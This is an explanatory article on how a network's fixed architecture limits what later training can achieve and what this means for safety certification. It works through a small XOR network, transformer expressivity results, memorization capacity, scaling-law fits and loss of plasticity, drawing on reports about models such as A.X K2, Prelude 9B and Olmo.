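# Fixed Neural Network Designs, Architecture Search and Network Growth: Limits on Improvement and Consequences for Safety Certification

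## What is fixed before training, and why

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns a list of input numbers into output numbers through many small, adjustable calculations. Such networks recognize images, translate text, steer vehicles and write software. Engineers first choose the network's architecture, or design, which specifies how many layers of calculation it has, how wide each layer is, which parts connect to which, and what operations they perform. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside that structure, called weights or parameters, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Training normally leaves the architecture unchanged, which limits what more training can achieve. The distinction between architecture and weights also matters for judging whether a network is safe, because some facts about the network follow from its architecture alone,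 while others hold only for a particular set of weights.

### Units, layers and training

The building block is the unit. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds one further number (the bias) and passes the total through a non-linear function. For inputs x1 to xn the total is

z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b

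and the unit's output is f(z). Perhaps the most common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise.

A layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, extra layers would be useless, because multiplying the input by one table of weights and then by a second gives the same result as multiplying it once by a single combined table.

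Training starts from small random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function combines the network's errors on those examples into one number. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats. The learning rate sets the length of the step.

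Jurafsky and Martin separate the parameters, which gradient descent finds, from the hyperparameters, which a designer picks. The hyperparameters include both the architecture and training settings such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step. For questions of safety and later change, it is better to separate the architecture from the training settings, because engineers can alter the learning rate during a run without changing the network's shape, whereas the architecture determines how many weights exist. OpenEuroLLM, a European research consortium, documents its language model Prelude 9B with one table for the design (36 layers, a width of 4,096, and so on) and another for the training settings. It also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), a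 laboratory can pick an early checkpoint and look up what was happening in the run at that point. The checkpoints share one design but have different weights. A network is called frozen when its architecture and weights no longer change.

### A network with nine parameters

A network small enough to check by hand makes the distinction concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and one output:

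h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The example comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2020) reproduces it. Jurafsky and Martin draw the same network with a ReLU on the output too. The output here is linear, which gives the same results on the four inputs below.

The network has nine parameters. The four weights from the two inputs to the two hidden units all equal 1, and the hidden units have biases of 0 and −1. The weights from the hidden units to the output are 1 and −2, and the output has a bias of 0. The two zero biases count as parameters because training could change them.

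| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on, a function called exclusive or (XOR). The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on. The second stays off until both inputs are on, and the output then subtracts twice its value, which cancels the count of 2. The formulas also produce an output for inputs other than 0 and 1. For instance, y is 1 at x1 = x2 = 0.5, but the four rows of the table don't determine the right answer there.

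To see gradient descent at work, suppose that training has found eight of the nine numbers and that the last weight, the one on h2, stands at −1 where it should be −2. The first three rows still come out right. For the input (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1 = 1 and the target is 0. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is 1 and its slope with respect to this weight is 2 × (error of 1) × (h2 of 1) = 2. At a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves down by 0.2, to −1.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to −2. (In a real run all nine numbers move at once, which makes the path less direct.)

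Changing −2 to −1.7 changes the weights but not the architecture. Adding a third hidden unit would change the architecture, and the unit's two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight would bring the total to thirteen parameters.

### Why engineers settle the design first

That third unit shows why gradient descent cannot choose an architecture the way it chooses weights. The small network's loss is a function of nine numbers, and training changes only their values, so no training step can produce a network with thirteen parameters. A slope measures the effect of a very small change, and a layer cannot be added in very small fractions. An engineer could write a third unit into the program with an outgoing weight of zero. The loss would then have a slope with respect to that weight, but only because the engineer had already enlarged the design. Neural architecture search, the automatic choice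 of a design, needs additional methods to get around this problem.

The other reasons are practical ones, and engineers can overcome each of them at a price.

One lies in the optimizer, the program that carries out the steps. Most optimizers in current use do more than follow the latest slope. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, used a common one called AdamW to train A.X K2, a language model with 688 billion parameters, and documented the run in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). For every weight, AdamW keeps a running average m of the slope g and a running average v of its square. With SK Telecom's settings the updates are

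m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.95·v + 0.05·g²

and, leaving aside some small corrections, the weight moves by the learning rate times m/√v. The nine-parameter network would need eighteen such averages. A.X K2 needed almost 1.4 trillion, which at two bytes each fill about 2.75 terabytes. A weight that joins halfway through has no averages, so its first steps depend on one or two noisy batches of examples while its neighbors' steps draw on many. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, point to recent methods for enlarging networks that carry over the optimizer's averages along with the weights. An outsider who has downloaded only the weights cannot do that. The difficulty should not be exaggerated, however. At SK Telecom's settings the averages lose nearly all trace of older slopes within several dozen steps, in a run of more than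 100,000, so a missing history ought to be a passing disturbance.

Hardware constrains the design more tightly. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers plan in detail how to divide it. A.X K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which nearly every layer holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. SK Telecom chose 256 experts per layer partly because 256 is a power of two and a multiple of 128, which suits both the division among chips and the block sizes the chips use to multiply matrices. Eight chips share the experts of a layer, 32 to a chip. The engineers also split the stack of 61 layers into successive pieces and assigned them to different groups of chips. Adding a layer to one piece would slow down its group and leave the others waiting.

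The same pressure had a smaller effect on Prelude 9B. Its vocabulary has 262,145 entries, which cannot be divided evenly among the four chips that share the table. OpenEuroLLM therefore padded the table to 262,272 rows, 127 of which represent no text. Because the model has separate tables for input and output, about a million of its parameters exist only to make the division convenient. Developers can still change how they divide the work. When SK Telecom moved on to longer texts, it had two chips, and later eight, share each text. But such a change takes engineering time, during which hundreds of costly chips may stand idle.

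The last reason is that engineers use small runs to decide the size of a large one in advance. SK Telecom had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, some 860,000 chip-hours. It treated the computation available in that time as fixed and used scaling laws to derive the total number of parameters, and from that the number of experts. Scaling laws are curves fitted to smaller runs that predict how the loss falls with size and data. The company also used them to set the learning rate and the batch size. It first tested one component, a gate that damps extreme values inside the network, on a model of 20 billion parameters. The gate improved the loss, but adding a normalization step did not improve it further, so the full-size model got only the gate, which reduced training speed by about 5%. Nvidia similarly built *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) by extending the design of a smaller model, Nemotron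 3 Super, to 550 billion parameters.

Settings chosen this way are specific to the network's size. Mallik and colleagues tuned a small network 48 units wide, then used its best settings unchanged to train wider networks from scratch. The results got worse as width increased. When they rescaled the settings for width using a published rule, the results came close to the best found by an exhaustive search of settings. An engineer who widens a network during training therefore also has to revise its settings, and the forecast used to set the budget no longer applies to that network.

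### What SK Telecom fixed and what it changed

The A.X K2 run shows where the line between fixed and changeable falls in practice.

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | unchanged |
| Experts per layer | 256, of which 8 work on each token | unchanged |
| Vocabulary | 163,840 tokens | unchanged |
| Training text | 6.4 trillion tokens, broad | 1.4 trillion tokens, strictly filtered; then long documents |
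| Length of each training text | 4,096 tokens | 32,000, then 128,000 tokens |
| Attention | all earlier positions | 2,048 selected positions |
| Training on instructions and dialogue | a small share, late in pre-training | two rounds of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |

The data can change during training because examples pass through a network without altering its shape. The post-training in the bottom row also changes only the weights. SK Telecom fine-tuned the model on about nine million sample responses, some 83,000 of them safety examples, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, partly for safety as well. Any caution the model learned in this phase is therefore in its weights, and a model with the same architecture but different weights may not have it. The fixed shape was also useful at the end of pre-training, when the company averaged the last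 six checkpoints weight by weight, which requires every checkpoint to have its weights arranged in the same way.

A language model can usually be extended to longer texts partway through training, with little change to its design. A.X K2, like most language models, is a transformer, a type of network that applies the same weights at every position in a text, so a longer text needs more computation but no additional weights. The way the model encodes position does have to change. SK Telecom raised one constant in that encoding from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and continued training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a middle stage on 100 billion, and only then an extension to long texts. OpenEuroLLM's published checkpoints come from training on texts of 4,096 tokens, and Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* reports a limit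 of 256,000 for the released Prelude. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) deletes the position encoding entirely during the extension. It reports that this worked better on the longest texts than rescaling the encoding, and attributes the result partly to other layers in the model that also track position. Deleting the encoding is a mild change of architecture, since the encoding contains no trained weights.

Attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, is the real exception in the A.X K2 table. After the long-text stage, SK Telecom added an indexer, a new component with its own weights that selects 2,048 positions the model uses for each token. The engineers first trained the indexer alone, with everything else frozen, then resumed training the whole model. On LongBench, a test of long-text ability, the model scored 62.80 before the addition and 62.99 after it. So engineers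 can add a new part to a trained network late in its development, at least when the part is small and they train it separately before letting it affect the rest.

Early design choices that seemed unimportant can affect how well such late changes work. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes a pool of models with small design differences, each trained on 140 billion tokens. All of them were then extended to texts of 64,000 tokens with the same data in the same order. Scores before the extension mostly did not predict scores after it, even on a shorter version of the same test. A trial that stops before the extension can therefore favor a design that performs poorly afterward, when most of the budget has been spent.

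### Three responses to an unsuitable design

The easiest remedy is to choose a new design before the main training run, when a change requires only more small trials and an algorithm can propose and score the candidates. Developers can also alter an existing network, for example by growing it, which means adding units or layers and continuing to train. Mallik and colleagues observe that growth remains largely absent from production training despite years of research. They attribute this to methods that fit only certain architectures, a lack of guidance on how far a network can grow, and uncertainty about which settings to use afterwards.

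The remaining option is to start over. SK Telecom did so with A.X K2, which has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, A.X K1. The company kept the vocabulary and most of the data-processing methods but trained the new weights from scratch. Developers can also combine the last two responses. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a team copied the compatible core of an older model's weights into a new design, in place of random starting values. The team still did a full-length training run afterward, on about 12 trillion tokens, more than SK Telecom used for the whole of A.X K2.

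Certification also matters for a network in a safety-critical product. This is the formal approval of a system by a regulator or assessor, who may accept a certificate as part of the evidence. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated region. If developers alter an approved network or start over, the evidence still describes the old network, and someone must work out which parts of it hold for the new one.

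## Limits that a fixed design sets on later training

Training can only give the small XOR network a function that some choice of its nine numbers produces. The set of all such functions is the architecture's hypothesis class. Each hidden unit's output is zero on one side of a straight line in the (x1, x2) plane and rises steadily on the other, so the network's output is a surface of flat pieces that meet along at most two straight creases. Training can shift the creases and tilt the pieces, but it cannot produce a surface with three parallel creases, however many examples an engineer supplies.

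### Three sources of error

When a trained network performs badly, the fault may lie in the design, the data or the training procedure. Learning theory separates them with a sum. Let R be the average loss of a function on new inputs, and compare four functions: the best of any kind, the best in the hypothesis class, the member of the class that fits the available examples best ("data"), and the one that training actually finds. Then

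R(found) − R(best) = [R(class) − R(best)] + [R(data) − R(class)] + [R(found) − R(data)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. A new design can reduce the approximation error, more examples can reduce the estimation error, and better or longer training can reduce the optimization error.

The small network with its last weight still at −1 was a case of optimization error, since the same design computes XOR at −2. Estimation error appears when other weights fit the same examples. Consider

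h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

This version has the same architecture as the original and also matches all four rows of the XOR table, but at x1 = x2 = 0.5 it outputs 0, where the original outputs 1. The four examples give no reason to prefer either answer. A proof about the original's output at that point would therefore not hold for this version.

### A function that one unit cannot compute

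Approximation error is what remains even at the best weights. The classic case is a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- for (0, 0): b ≤ 0
- for (1, 0): w1 + b > 0
- for (0, 1): w2 + b > 0
- for (1, 1): w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Adding those for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no values of w1, w2 and b meet all four conditions.

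A similar argument shows that the nine-parameter network cannot compute XOR after losing one hidden unit. With a single ReLU unit, the output along any straight path can rise or fall but never do both. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output must be 0 at both ends, so it is also 0 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). On the path from (0, 1) to (1, 0), it must be 1 at both ends, so it is also 1 at that same midpoint, which is a contradiction. Two hidden units are therefore the minimum for this kind of network. Both proofs hold for every setting of the weights, so they remain valid after retraining.

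### Width and depth

If two hidden units allow two creases, more units allow more. Universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and others first proved in 1989, make the point general. Take any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance above zero. Some number of hidden units is then enough for a network with one hidden layer to stay within the tolerance everywhere in the region, given the right weights. (The first proofs used other non-linear functions, and later ones cover ReLU.)

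In these theorems, the required width depends on the function and the tolerance, so they guarantee nothing for a width that an engineer has already chosen. Suppose the target is x1² for x1 between 0 and 1. The network's two creases divide that interval into at most three pieces on which the output is a straight line, and at least one piece has length 1/3 or more. On a piece of length h, the best straight line has a maximum error of h²/8, so no setting of the nine parameters brings the network's maximum error below (1/3)²/8 = 1/72, or about 0.014. Reducing it to 0.0001 with a single hidden layer requires at least 35 units. The theorems also give no method for finding the weights, and they do not cover inputs outside the region.

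A deep network can need far fewer hidden units than a shallow one to compute the same function. As x1 + x2 goes from 0 to 2, the small network's output climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, making one peak. If that output feeds both inputs of an identical copy, the copy receives a sum that runs from 0 up to 2 and back, so its output makes two peaks. A third copy makes four. A chain of k copies has 2k hidden units and produces 2^k straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one change of slope along the path, so the same function takes at least 2^k − 1 units. For k = 10 that is 1,023 units against 20, and for k = 20 it is more than a million against 40. Matus Telgarsky used sawtooth functions of this kind in 2015 to prove that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size. The proof concerns functions built to favor depth and does not show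 how often real tasks resemble them.

### What one pass of a transformer can compute

A transformer processes all positions of a text at once, layer by layer. One pass through A.X K2 takes 61 layers in succession, whether the text has ten tokens or 100,000. This fixed depth limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. The limit can be described using circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if each gate may take any number of inputs and test whether at least k of them are on, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer of fixed depth, calculating with numbers of about log n bits, can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass.

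The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof. Every operation in a layer, such as a comparison or an average, can be done by a small, shallow circuit. Stacking these circuits for a constant number of layers gives a circuit of constant depth.

The shell game is a simple task that probably lies beyond this limit. Five objects change places in a long series of swaps, and the player must say where each one ends up. The order of the swaps matters, and a fixed number of layers seems too few to work through arbitrarily long lists of them. The problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1, which contains TC0 and which most theorists believe is larger. If it is larger, no weights let a fixed-depth transformer solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length. Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that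 it is not even known whether TC0 equals P, the class of all problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

The theorem also concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real model may still handle short games. A related limit requires no conjecture and applies when the numbers inside the transformer have a fixed number of bits, as on real chips. Such a transformer can compute only what AC0 circuits can, where AC0 is the same class without the threshold gates. Mathematicians proved decades ago that these circuits cannot decide whether most of their input bits are 1. The number format is therefore one of the design choices that set the limit, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports the same dependence on precision for transformers that repeat their layers.

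#### Written intermediate steps

A language model can spread its work over several passes by writing intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, and reading each one back on the next pass. In the shell game, it can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap. The number of successive operations then grows with the number of tokens written, while the architecture and weights stay the same.

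*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this helps depends on the number of steps. A number of steps proportional to log n adds little. With a number proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any machine that has a fixed number of internal states, which covers the shell game. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a matching construction that imitates any circuit of T gates in T written steps. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, under somewhat idealized rules for attention and normalization. Measurements are needed to determine whether training finds such weights and how much real models gain from longer reasoning.

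A safety argument needs to distinguish between one forward pass and many. A proof that a design cannot do something in one pass holds however much the network is retrained. But the proof no longer applies if an operator lets the same network, without any change to its weights, write a thousand tokens before it answers.

#### Depth that grows slowly with the input

A network can track the shell game with fewer than one layer per swap. It can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can do this with 4·⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the length adds four layers to this number. A network can use the same method to determine whether a path joins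 two points in a graph, with each round doubling the length of the paths it has checked.

The formula also gives the list length that a fixed depth is guaranteed to handle. With 32 layers, log2 n can be at most 6, so the construction covers 64 swaps. (The paper's introduction gives 107, which ignores the rounding.) With 61 layers, the depth of A.X K2, it covers 16,384. A list of 128,000 swaps would take 73 layers. These lengths are lower bounds, because a better construction might handle longer lists with the same depth.

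Width is a poor substitute for depth. At fixed depth, a transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal tested the prediction by training models on 100 million sequences from a version of the shell game. For each model size, they took the best of several runs and recorded the longest input on which accuracy was at least 95%. According to their fitted curves, a model 6 layers deep and 512 units wide can handle about 23 swaps. Doubling the width raises that to about 30, while quadrupling the depth raises it to about 310. The width curve was fitted to only four widths, and the results reflect failures of the optimizer as well as limits of the design. Still, the trained models needed about 4.8 more layers for each doubling of input length, which is close to the 4 in the proof.

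#### Changing the operation instead of the size

Another way past the limit is to replace some of the attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* replaced three out of every four with recurrent layers, which read the text in order and update a memory of fixed size. This memory suits tasks such as tracking the ball in a shell game. Recurrent layers alone do badly at looking up one item in a long list, because the list doesn't fit in the memory, so the remaining attention layers handle the lookup. In small experiments with short computer programs, the transformer failed as the number of swaps grew, and the recurrent network failed as the list grew. The hybrid remained near-perfect on swaps, lookup and tasks that combined them.

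Much of the difference came from one constant in the recurrent layer. At each token, the layer multiplies its memory by a matrix computed from the text. In the common formula, this matrix can average two stored values but cannot swap them. Doubling one term makes a swap possible. Without the doubling, the recurrent network's accuracy on 64 swaps fell to 21%, about the same as guessing among five answers. Training could not have corrected this, because the constant is a fixed part of the operation and not a weight.

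### How much the weights can store

A fixed design also limits how much information a network can hold. If each weight occupies 16 bits, a network of N parameters has at most 2^(16N) settings, so it cannot store more than 16 bits per parameter. Trained networks store much less than this.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the memorization capacity of language models by training them on random data, which contain no pattern to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the whole dataset with and without the model's predictions. The difference is the amount the model has memorized. They repeated this with larger and larger datasets until the amount stopped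 rising. One model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 35,700 sequences.

Across models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, storage levelled off at an average of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with one billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, though this extrapolates to a network fifty times larger than any in the experiment. Gradient descent may miss better solutions, so the measured average is a lower bound on what the design could hold. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits were not used for storage.

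Storage seems to grow in proportion to model size, but the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter does not hold for every task. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts that the model had seen 1,000 times each, and 0.7 after compressing each weight to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 on examples with random labels. For a model with one billion parameters, these results and the 3.6 figure correspond to roughly 90 to 450 megabytes.

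Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the highest estimate, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text's size. Such a model cannot have memorized most of its training text word for word, and retraining the same design would not change that. It could still have memorized particular documents, so a privacy assessor would have to test whether its weights contain a given medical record.

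The number of parameters is only a rough measure of what a network can do. Doubling the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged. Each of the two hidden units in the nine-parameter network has this redundancy, so small changes to the parameters can alter the function in at most seven independent ways. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, shows that the parameter count is in general only an upper bound on the number of independent ways the function can change. Lok also points out that researchers use the word "capacity" for a network's size, for the range of functions it can represent and for its ability to go on learning.

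### The part of the loss that more data cannot remove

For language models, engineers estimate the effect of a fixed size from scaling laws. The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are the fitted constants, with E representing the unpredictability of the text itself. As D grows without limit, B/D^β approaches zero, but A/N^α does not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore interprets the term in N as approximation error and the term in D as estimation error.

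The best-known constants come from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original curve fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the printed constants had lost accuracy through rounding. Their corrected version is

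L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For one billion parameters, N^0.3478 is about 1,350, so the size term is 482.01/1,350 ≈ 0.36. For ten billion, it is 482.01/3,006 ≈ 0.16. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A size term of 0.36 therefore makes the geometric average of p about 30% lower than it would be without that term. With 20 billion training tokens, the billion-parameter model's data term is also about 0.36. With 500 billion tokens, the most in Hoffmann's runs, the data term falls to 0.11 while the size term remains at 0.36.

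These constants describe the models and texts of 2022. *Olmo Hybrid* includes newer fits for a standard transformer and the hybrid design, based on models of 60 million to one billion parameters. It sets both exponents to 0.22 to make the comparison steadier.

| Fit | A | α | Size term at 1 billion | Size term at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
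| Besiroglu and colleagues | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, transformer | 71.8 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| *Olmo Hybrid*, hybrid | 70.1 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The 2024 correction hardly changed the size term, but the newer fits at least double it, partly because the test text differs. More fundamentally, the data do not separate E from A/N^α very well, because a curve with a low floor and a slow decline can pass through the same points as one with a high floor and a fast decline. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out E changes the exponent by a factor of nearly two. In the fits of *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), E came out close to zero, and raising it to 0.729 barely changed the paper's other conclusions.

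Olmo 3 allows a direct comparison of two model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.17 after training on 5.9 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model reached 2.02 on slightly less data, 5.5 trillion tokens. The newer transformer constants predict a gap of about 0.14 from size alone, close to the actual 0.15, while the corrected 2022 constants predict about 0.07. The 7-billion hybrid, which uses a different kind of layer, reached 2.14. On this evidence, a fixed size does raise the loss, by more than the older fit implies, and changing the kind of layer removes some of that loss without adding parameters.

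Researchers are still studying how the design enters the formula. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changing the architecture alters the coefficients A and B but not the exponents. The Olmo fits are compatible with this proposal. With the exponents held equal, the hybrid had a clear advantage in B, at 83.7 against 94.9, which means it learns more from each token. The difference in A was too small to be conclusive.

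How much any design can still improve also depends on the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for 512-byte passages of text by extrapolating from public models. The best public model in that comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reaches 0.638, about 7% above the floor.

Unlike the XOR result, none of these numbers is a proven limit. A scaling law is fitted to the losses that training reached, not to the lowest losses the architecture allows, so its size term includes some optimization error. A better training method could bring the same architecture's loss below the curve.

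### Smaller networks inside a larger one

A fixed design matters less when it is large, because a large network contains many smaller ones. If the small network is given a third hidden unit, setting that unit's outgoing weight to zero recovers every function of the nine-parameter design. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a layer whose output weights are all zero passes the input through unchanged, and a 61-layer design contains the corresponding 60-layer one. Extra units and layers therefore cannot increase the approximation error. *Olmo Hybrid* recommends making the hypothesis class as rich as training at scale allows and using the optimizer to select a function within it. Older theory predicted that a richer class would fit accidents of the data, but this is less of a concern because large networks seem to favor simple functions in practice.

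Setting weights to zero can only remove parts of a network, so it cannot add a third hidden unit to a network with two, take a fixed-depth transformer beyond the complexity class TC0, or let a recurrent layer swap two values if its design prevents this. An engineer who relies on the smaller networks inside a large one must therefore guess the largest requirement correctly at the start.

Larger networks also need more computation for each training token. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens (D). Parameters set to zero still count on ordinary chips, which take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. For a network with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the corrected 2022 formula predicts a loss of 2.53. With the same computation, a network with four billion parameters can train on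 only five billion tokens, and the predicted loss rises to 2.63. The larger network can represent better functions, but the training run is too short to find them.

Gradient descent can also become unable to use parts of a design. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every training example, the gradient of the loss is zero for its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, so gradient descent on those examples doesn't change them. This is one cause of loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. Two networks with the same architecture have the same hypothesis class, but one may no longer be able to reach much of it through further training.

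## Telling a limit of the design from a failure of training

A flat loss curve looks the same whether a design has reached its limit or its training has gone wrong. Suppose the bias of the first hidden unit in the nine-parameter network has drifted from 0 to −3. The sum x1 + x2 − 3 is negative for all four rows of the XOR table, so the unit outputs zero on every row, and gradient descent on those rows can no longer change it. The second unit cannot compute XOR alone, and the best available output is y = 2/3 − (2/3)·h2. This gives 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, with a total squared error of 2/3. An engineer who sees only that error might conclude that two hidden units are too few, although the same design computes XOR exactly with other weights.

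### Four tests

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample: train on a few dozen examples until the network fits them exactly | The code, loss function and optimizer work. Performance on new inputs remains unknown. | Suspect a bug, a bad learning rate or inactive units. Blame the design only if a proof rules the function out. |
| Fresh start: train a new network of the same design on the same data | The old network's training history is at fault. | The history is probably not to blame. The design, the data and the training recipe remain suspects. |
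| Larger network: train a bigger member of the same family | If nothing else has helped, suspect the design. Larger networks can also be easier to train. | Size alone is probably not the obstacle. The data, the recipe or a feature common to all sizes may be. |
| Distillation: train the same design on a stronger network's outputs | The design had room for improvement. | Little follows. The outputs may have been too few or the training too short. |

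One better run with the same architecture proves that better weights exist, but no number of failed runs proves that they don't. Proving that requires an argument that covers every setting of the weights, such as the one for XOR. A network's failure at a dangerous task in a safety test is therefore evidence about its present weights, but only weak evidence about what the same design could do after more training.

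Before the small-sample test, the engineer turns off any setting that deliberately prevents an exact fit, such as a penalty on large weights, and checks that no two identical inputs have different answers. Memory is rarely the obstacle, because at 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters can store about 3.6 million bits, far more than the labels of a few dozen examples. The network with the drifted bias fails on just four rows, and retraining it from a few new random starts would probably show that the design is not at fault.

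If retraining from scratch brings no improvement, the training recipe may still be at fault, because both runs used the same one. *DAPO* (2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available language model from Alibaba. With plain reinforcement learning (RL), the model reached 30% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 problems for strong high-school students. Five changes to the recipe raised the score to 50% without changing the architecture. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding questions on which the model's attempts had all failed or all succeeded, because the model learns nothing from such questions in this kind of RL.

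### Loss of plasticity

When a fresh network beats the old one, loss of plasticity is the usual suspect. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, made this comparison on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained an 18-layer network on five classes and then added five more at a time, with 200 passes through the data at each stage. At every stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 classes and ended with an accuracy 5% below the new network's. The old classes stayed in the training data, so forgetting does not explain the gap. (Forgetting is a separate failure, and Lok shows that it need not involve a loss of capacity.)

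A longer series of tasks did more damage. Dohare and colleagues made thousands of two-way classification tasks by pairing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a photograph collection, with 1,200 training images per task. One network learned the tasks in turn and classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a network with no hidden layers, at every learning rate tested.

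Training can also fail when the task stays the same. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on ground with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. This may be partly because a robot's behavior determines what data it sees, so the data shift as its behavior changes.

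#### What changes inside the network

More and more units become inactive. When a network was trained at one common learning rate on a series of 800 digit-recognition tasks, up to 25% of its units stopped responding to any example. With Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, the share rose early to about 60%.

The outputs of the remaining units also become more redundant, which researchers measure with a layer's effective rank. They tabulate the layer's outputs, with one row per example and one column per unit, and compute the table's singular values σ1, σ2 and so on, which measure how strong the outputs are along independent directions. With p_k as each value's share of their sum,

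effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k·ln p_k)

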